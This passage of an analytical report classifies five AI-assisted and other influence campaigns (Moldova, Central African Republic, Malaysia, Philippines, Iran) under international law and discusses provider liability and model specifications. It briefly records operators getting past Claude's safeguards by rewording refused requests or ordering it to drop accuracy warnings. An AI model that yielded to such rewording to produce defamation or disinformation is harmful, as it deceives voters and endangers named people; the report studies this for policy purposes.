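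Sanctions are a more immediate risk. American companies generally may not provide services to people or organisations that the US government has blocked, and they can face civil penalties even if they did not know whom they were serving. The four people whose work Anthropic traced to Russian state media had tried to hide their identities, and their output reached sanctioned outlets. Asking whom a customer acts for is therefore part of complying with sanctions as well as judging hostility.

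A company may also be liable for helping others commit crimes. According to the United Nations, most international criminal decisions require a person to have knowingly given practical assistance or encouragement that had a substantial effect on the crime. Covert persuasion is not an international crime, so this liability will rarely apply to an influence campaign. It could apply if a provider knew that a customer was using its model to incite genocide or write instructions for killing prisoners.

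Not checking how a customer uses the model is a poor strategy for a company, even though such liability depends on what the company knows. Under the UN principles, careful checks help a company show that it took reasonable steps, although they do not guarantee that it will avoid liability. A company that does not check also gives up the chance to stop the harm.

The UN principles are relevant in many more cases than criminal law. Under them, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even where national law requires less, so a customer's domestic approval is not enough. A state agency counts as a business relationship, and in armed conflict companies should also respect humanitarian law. The principles do not create legal liability, which depends largely on national law.

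Under the principles, a company's responsibility depends on how closely it is involved in a harm. A company that contributes to the harm should stop contributing and use its influence to reduce any harm that remains. A company whose product is linked to the harm only through a business relationship should try to influence the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. A provider whose model writes the false polling messages appears to be contributing to the harm. If the model only translated the ministry's weather reports while another company wrote the messages, the link would be much weaker, and ending the service might hurt people who rely on the reports.

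### Writing sovereignty into the model

Another approach is to train the model itself to respect other states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers define how their models should behave. They worry that a rival might start a preventive war before AI gave the United States an overwhelming advantage, and they list very well designed influence operations among the capabilities that might cause such fear. A model trained on such a specification would be less likely to help threaten another state's survival. Publishing the specification would also signal American intentions, even if officials could get round it.

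They regard a firm guarantee as far more ambitious. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training. Foreign governments would struggle to confirm that the specification governed every American model, including secret ones. The guarantee would also have to hold each time a model helped build its successor, and any technique for locking in respect for sovereignty could also be used to lock in bad principles.

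The word "sovereignty" is also hard to apply to influence campaigns because states disagree about what it prohibits. On the Chinese or Iranian view, a foreign report that undermines public order may infringe sovereignty, so a model that followed this view might refuse to help a journalist expose a corrupt minister. On the British view, sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace, so a model would have no such rule to follow. A developer would do better to name the prohibited conduct. For example, it could tell the model not to impersonate another country's election authority or create fake citizens of that country to sway a vote. The instruction should apply to every government, including the developer's own.

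The specification would also have to cover the version that governments use. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's published specification, which it calls a constitution, does not govern the Claude that the military uses. A promise about sovereignty that covered only the public product would not apply to the customers most able to violate sovereignty.

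## Five real campaigns classified

Unlike in the invented case of Arland and Belmora, outsiders may not know who paid for a real campaign, whether the target government agreed to it or how the messages affected the people who saw them. Five campaigns between 2020 and 2026 show how far the legal steps can be applied when such facts are missing. None was a use of force in its own right, so their classification depends on the later steps.

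### False claims about Moldova's president

Moldova elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025. One of the four people whom Anthropic linked to Russian state media was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a branch of a Russian state news service. This person used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into articles in Russian, and amplified invented, defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu before the vote. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed.

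The only published reach figure is about 2,000 views, for one Telegram post that matched Claude's text. RIA Novosti's audience is much larger, but Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude. It did not assign the operation a category on the Breakout Scale, which fits poorly when a state already owns a news agency.

It is fairly clear that Russian state media published the work. To hold Russia responsible, Moldova would also need evidence that officials ordered the claims about Sandu or that the outlet was exercising public power when it ran them, and no such evidence is public.

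The conduct was probably lawful even if an order exists, so the gap matters less than it seems. The stories did not stop Moldova from holding the election or counting the votes, so they were not coercive on the reading that best fits existing law, and they did not clearly interfere with a governmental function. Even Costa Rica's broad position specifically mentions only lies about candidates. Sandu was not a candidate for parliament, so Moldova would have to rely on that position's more general words about false news. Ohlin's argument from self-determination covers only the outlets that hid where a story came from, so it does not cover Sputnik, which is widely known to be run by Russia. It is therefore fairly clear that the campaign was an unfriendly but lawful act. Russia is still badly placed to defend it, because it has signed an agreement that treats information harmful to other states'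 political systems as a threat.

If Sputnik Moldova had openly applied to be a customer, sanctions would probably have required an American provider to refuse it. A provider in a country without such sanctions could have translated and edited articles that the outlet published under its own name. It should have refused to write the invented claims, or stories meant to look as if they independently confirmed one another.

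The prompts can be better evidence than the articles. In one of the Russian state media cases, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company stopped from December 2025 onwards, so its ban came too late for the September vote, and only a refusal by the model could have made a difference.

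### Friendly propaganda in the Central African Republic

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily content for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, whose work Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Most of the material Anthropic sampled supported the government and Wagner and attacked France and the opposition, and it read as if local journalists had written it. Some of the content also reached the national broadcaster, through a deal that exchanged airtime for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

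Anthropic put the operation in Category Four, the highest rating it gave any of the nine influence operations in the report, because the operation's content aired daily on the radio, and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic published no estimate of how many people listened.

The case for Russian responsibility is stronger here than in Moldova. Anthropic connected the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner. Anthropic says the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took control of Politology in late 2023. If that is right, Russia is responsible for the work whether the operator was an SVR officer or a contractor following SVR orders. A court would want to see the evidence for the SVR link, and Anthropic has not published all of it.

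#### Did the government agree?

There are signs that the government consented. The operator prepared several texts for the president's spokesperson, and employment contracts at the station required loyalty to the president as well as to "Russia and its contingent". A state broadcaster gave the content airtime. In the American view, which Ney set out in 2020 and CCDCOE quotes, real consent would defeat a claim of prohibited intervention.

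But using a text does not authorise the operation that produced it. A spokesperson may accept a draft without knowing that its author also runs a covert campaign, and a broadcaster that accepts training places may think the programmes are ordinary. Consent obtained by deception is not valid. Permission for Russian forces to be in the country would not cover a propaganda operation either.

The forged documents are the part of the campaign that the government is least likely to have agreed to. The operator used original design files to fake communications from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie. Someone inside the government may have supplied the files, but that would not show that the government approved the forgeries. If it did not, the forgeries probably violated the country's sovereignty, because issuing orders and notices in the name of the security forces is a governmental function.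 The case for a violation would be stronger if officials or citizens had acted on the forgeries, but no published evidence shows that anyone did.

If the president did approve everything, his country has no complaint against Russia, but its citizens still have their rights. The operator kept files on opposition politicians and asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator wrote a version that relied on anonymous sources. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrong can be responsible for that help. If the security forces had detained or killed people because of such accusations, the president's approval would not have been a defence for Russia.

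The tentative conclusions are that the radio content was probably lawful between the two states if the government knew what it was, and that the forgeries probably breached sovereignty if the government did not know what they were.

A provider could have refused most of this work without settling whether the government had consented, because the campaign either way deceived its listeners about who was speaking. The provider should have ended the contract over the forgeries and the request to name militants, whatever the government had agreed to.

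### A Turkish company and Malaysia's voters

No one has shown that a state was responsible for the campaign in Malaysia, and it may not have been foreign in the relevant sense. Anthropic traced the platform behind it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold the platform as a service. It managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and the fake news site Malaysia Pulse, whose web address dates from May 2026. The operator also produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. The platform combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. It covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies, according to CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026).

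The largest numbers in this case are unreliable because they count activity that the operator claimed to have manufactured, and Anthropic could not verify them. The platform's own records listed millions of views and reactions for a senior official's account, and one request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister. Anthropic found no sign that the material had reached genuine communities and rated the campaign Category Two.

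Nothing published suggests that Turkey's government ordered the work. The identity of the client is still open:

- A Malaysian party or official may have paid. The campaign would then be a domestic one with a foreign supplier, much like a candidate who hires an advertising agency abroad.
- Another government may have paid. The site republished Russian and Chinese state material with the source removed, which is a reason to ask the question, though the material may simply have been free to copy.
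- Nobody may have paid yet. The company was looking for customers, so support for the prime minister could have been a demonstration or an attempt to win favour.

The campaign helped the prime minister, but that also does not prove he knew about it. If a Malaysian ministry did commission the accounts, its conduct would count as Malaysia's own, but the rules on intervention and sovereignty would not apply because they protect states from each other. Malaysia is not a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the treaty right to a genuine election would not apply either, and the matter would be left to Malaysian law.

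The youth wing of the MCA, a Malaysian political party, and the Barisan Nasional coalition have since called for a joint investigation and stronger laws ahead of the next general election (The Straits Times, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, asked Anthropic for more information about the "alleged foreign-linked operation" (The Star, *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation*, 2026). As of 23 November, the investigation had made no progress because the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic's answer (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026).

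The operator had sought a contract with the same regulator, the MCMC. Anthropic found no evidence that it got one, but a joint investigation would be easier to trust than one the MCMC ran alone.

On the published evidence, no state has broken international law. An invoice showing that a state paid for the campaign could change that conclusion, but even if the client turned out to be a foreign ministry, fake accounts and invented scandals would probably amount only to an unfriendly act.

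This was one of the provider's easier decisions, because the customer could not have explained why a defence against disinformation needed fake accounts. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator's bargaining over the wording justified reviewing the whole account, because each new wording may get past the model. After the ban, the provider's records may be the best evidence of who the client was. The provider should give them to investigators through a proper legal process and take some care over which officials receive them.

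### The Pentagon and Sinovac

The American campaign against Chinese vaccines began in the spring of 2020, before language models could have written its posts. Reuters revealed it in June 2024 in an investigation that Interaksyon republished as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Military personnel and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. One post in Tagalog said these products were fake but the virus was real. China's Sinovac vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines from March 2021 until early 2022.

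Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Together, the military's fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Even 50,000 followers would be fewer than 1 in 2,000 Filipinos, though posts can reach people who don't follow the account. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the material or whether anyone died because of it.

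The campaign also ran in Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts exploited fears that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin. X's internal investigation linked more than 150 accounts there to US Central Command and its contractors.

#### Who was responsible?

American responsibility is clearer than any other government's in these five cases. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document in which the Pentagon told the Philippine government that it had sent messages questioning Sinovac's safety and efficacy. The military's own posts were therefore acts of the United States.

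Individual posts are harder to attribute. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters quoted, and declined to say whether contractors were. An internal review found that military leaders had not controlled their contractors closely enough. Weak supervision would not prevent attribution to the United States if it had ordered the campaign against the vaccine.

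#### Measuring the campaign against New Zealand's example

New Zealand published its position in December 2020, while the campaign was running. Its examples of possible prohibited intervention, which CCDCOE reproduces, include a "prolonged and coordinated" disinformation operation that significantly undermines a state's public health efforts during a pandemic. The American campaign closely matches parts of that description.

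| Part of New Zealand's test | The Philippine campaign |
|---|---|
| Prolonged | Yes: it lasted more than a year |
| Coordinated | Yes: one military centre and its contractors ran it |
| Disinformation | Partly: the speakers were invented and some claims were false, but "don't trust China" is an opinion |
| Significantly undermines public health efforts | Not shown |
| Intention to deprive the state of control | Doubtful: the officers' stated target was China |

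Vaccination was slow. In June 2021, when President Duterte threatened to jail people who refused a vaccine, only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. But vaccines had arrived only that March. Many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a 2016 controversy over a dengue vaccine, and many distrusted China over the South China Sea. The campaign tried to deepen both kinds of distrust, and nobody has measured how far it succeeded.

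On intention, a senior officer told Reuters that the planners had been looking at "how we could drag China through the mud" rather than at public health. The remark suggests indifference to the vaccination programme more than a plan to take control of it, though it would be a poor excuse if the planners knew that Filipinos would refuse the only vaccine they could get. New Zealand allows intention to be inferred from effects in some circumstances, but evidence of the effects is missing here.

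Other governments' texts also leave room for doubt. Costa Rica says disinformation affecting health policy may be a prohibited intervention. In 2021, Italy wanted more study of influence activities that undermine a state's ability to protect public health in a pandemic. The American position of the same year covers attempts to interfere *coercively* with that ability, so the United States could argue that persuading people to distrust a vaccine was not coercion.

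The Philippines has a better argument under sovereignty, because managing an epidemic is a governmental function and a sovereignty claim does not require coercion. It would still have to show that the posts hampered the programme and did more than add to an existing debate about it. A claim that the campaign was a use of force would fail for lack of the same proof, and also because the link between a post and a death was so indirect. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the covenant most directly concerned with health, does not bind the United States, which signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

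The campaign is best described as a possible sovereignty violation, with a weaker claim of prohibited intervention. Of the five campaigns, it has the clearest evidence of who was responsible but the least settled legal classification. No public evidence suggests that the Philippine government consented. At a Senate hearing in June 2024, Senator Imee Marcos asked whether the campaign had violated international law and whether her country had any legal recourse.

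#### Would a provider have treated the Pentagon like anyone else?

The campaign had legal support in the United States. An order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 let commanders bypass the State Department when they ran such operations against China and Russia, and Congress affirmed the military's authority the same year. At least six senior State Department officials objected but were overruled. A provider relying on a lawful-use clause would have had little basis for refusing to support the campaign.

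A company's private objection to an allied government may not end a campaign quickly. Facebook staff spotted the fake accounts in the summer of 2020 and warned the Pentagon that they broke Facebook's rules. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism, asked Facebook to leave them up and promised to stop the Covid messages. The messages continued into 2021, and Facebook then went to President Biden's National Security Council, which ordered an end to them that spring. Reuters still found deceptive Covid posts from that summer.

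A provider should therefore have refused to write posts for fake Filipino accounts, and suspended the contractor's access when the promise proved false. Few American companies would have hesitated to do this if China's military had used 300 such accounts to call Pfizer's vaccine fake. The provider could have continued the Pentagon's other work, and messages comparing the vaccines' trial results would have been acceptable if they were openly from the United States.

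The Pentagon has since changed its rules. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the policy restricts messages aimed at whole populations. A provider can therefore usefully ask whether the embassy knows about a campaign, and may well put that question to a contractor first. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT, the main contractor for the vaccine campaign, won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services to the military.

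### Calls for revolt during the war with Iran

On 23 June 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes reportedly lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 an account on X posted a video that appeared to show the prison entrance exploding. Several international news organisations republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake. By 12:36 connected accounts were telling Iranians that the area was safe and urging them to go to the prison and free the inmates.

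In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake profiles that they named PRISONBREAK. The profiles dated from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts appeared after January 2025. The network used AI-generated video, fake BBC reports and recycled protest footage to urge Iranians to overthrow their government.

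Most of the calls to go to Evin had very few views, though one had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, and nobody stormed the prison. Videos encouraging people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies had between 20,000 and 60,000 views each. The researchers did not assign the network a Breakout category. The prison video would count as Category Four because mainstream media repeated it uncritically, but much of the rest probably belongs in a lower category.

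#### Was it Israel?

The researchers concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. They considered American involvement less likely and involvement by another government unlikely, and said they could not attribute the network conclusively. The main evidence is timing, since few outsiders could have known about the strike in advance. A second, professionally edited video about the prison appeared within an hour of the last bombs. The accounts' posting hours also roughly matched a Middle Eastern working day.

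Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, reposted the video of the fake explosion, but this is only limited evidence of Israeli responsibility, because the video also fooled experienced journalists. Dawn reported that a separate investigation by Israeli newspapers had found Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian that used fake personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. This makes Israeli responsibility more plausible but doesn't show that the same people ran both operations. Israel was probably responsible, but a court would need records showing who paid for the operation or ordered it.

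#### Before, during and after the fighting

Which law applies depends on the date. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 24 June. During those days the laws of war applied alongside any other rules still in force, and most of the campaign was propaganda of a kind they permit. Faking a video of a real attack is not perfidy by itself. The bank-queue videos and false reports of officials fleeing may have frightened people, but they were not threats of violence.

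The call to go to the prison is different because it sent civilians to a place that aircraft had just bombed. According to Iranian authorities, the strikes killed 80 people. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians in their military operations. Additional Protocol I contains this duty, and customary law imposes it on Israel and Iran, which have not ratified the protocol. If the operators coordinated with the air force and knew the bombing was over, the message was still reckless, because guards could have shot at a crowd. If they knew that more bombs might fall, the message would be very hard to reconcile with the duty.

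If Israel had no right to attack Iran, an influence campaign that formed part of the attack would also be illegal under the German approach, which assesses a combined operation as a whole.

Outside the war, the ban on intervention matters more. The network continued after the ceasefire, posting about unpaid salaries, water shortages and power cuts. In August it shared a version of a well-known protest song with lyrics that called for revolution and fabricated performances by three Iranian singers who had all been in prison. The video had only 466 YouTube views when the researchers wrote.

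Calls for people to rise up fit the rule against inciting violent overthrow better than anything in the other four cases. Iran can object that a call to revolt in a country whose police shoot protesters is in practice a call for violence. Israel, if responsible, could reply that Iranians have a long tradition of peaceful protest. In its published view, quoted by CCDCOE, Israel also describes the traditional rule as mainly concerning military intervention and support for armed groups that seek to overthrow a government, and the accounts had no known link to such a group. Costa Rica takes a broader view, under which posts that incite individuals to subvert a state's internal order may be unlawful.

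A ceasefire does not necessarily end an armed conflict, and the war resumed in 2026, so Israel might argue that the wartime rules applied throughout. The argument is weaker for the months before 13 June, when the network was already active. The posts made outside the fighting may have been a prohibited intervention. Those made during it were mostly lawful, apart from the call to go to the prison. Both conclusions assume Israel was responsible.

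A provider could reasonably help an army mislead enemy troops, but this audience was civilian, so the provider should have refused to invent BBC reports or show real singers performing lyrics they had never sung. If the customer had asked, before the bombing, for a video of Evin prison under attack, the request would have been a warning that an attack might be coming. The provider should then have refused it, suspended the work and taken urgent legal advice, though secrecy rules might have limited whom it could tell.

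### The results

| Campaign | Responsible state | Prohibited intervention? | Sovereignty or another duty? | Result and how firm it is | What the provider should have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about Moldova's president, 2025 | Russia, probable but not proved | No on most readings | Probably no breach | Unfriendly but lawful; fairly firm | Refuse the false claims; check sanctions first |
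| Radio in the Central African Republic, to 2026 | Russia, likely | No, if the government consented | Forged documents probably a breach without consent; people's rights remain | Lawful between the states or a sovereignty violation; weak, because consent is unknown | End the contract |
| Platform aimed at Malaysia, 2026 | None shown | Does not arise | None shown | No breach by a state; firm until the client is known | End the contract; answer lawful requests for evidence |
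| Vaccine campaign in the Philippines, 2020–21 | United States, admitted in part | Possible on New Zealand's view if the effect was significant | Possible interference with a governmental function | Possible sovereignty violation; weak, because the effect is unknown | Refuse the personas; suspend access if the work continues |
| Calls for revolt in Iran, 2025 | Israel, most likely | Possible for posts outside the fighting | Call to go to the prison may have broken the law of armed conflict | Possible prohibited intervention; moderate on law and responsibility | Refuse; suspend the work |

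Each campaign could move to a different category if one fact changed. If Russian officials had ordered Sputnik to publish a false polling date, the Moldovan case would become a prohibited intervention. If the Central African president had agreed in writing to the forgeries, his country could not claim that Russia had violated its sovereignty, but proof that he knew nothing would make that claim much stronger. In Malaysia, a contract with a foreign ministry would turn a private company's campaign into a state's unfriendly act. In the Philippines, a reliable study showing that the posts had caused large numbers of people to refuse vaccination would make a sovereignty violation probable. With proof that the planners had wanted that result, the case would fit New Zealand's example. If records showed that Israel had ordered peacetime posts calling for an armed uprising, the Iranian case would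 become a clear prohibited intervention.
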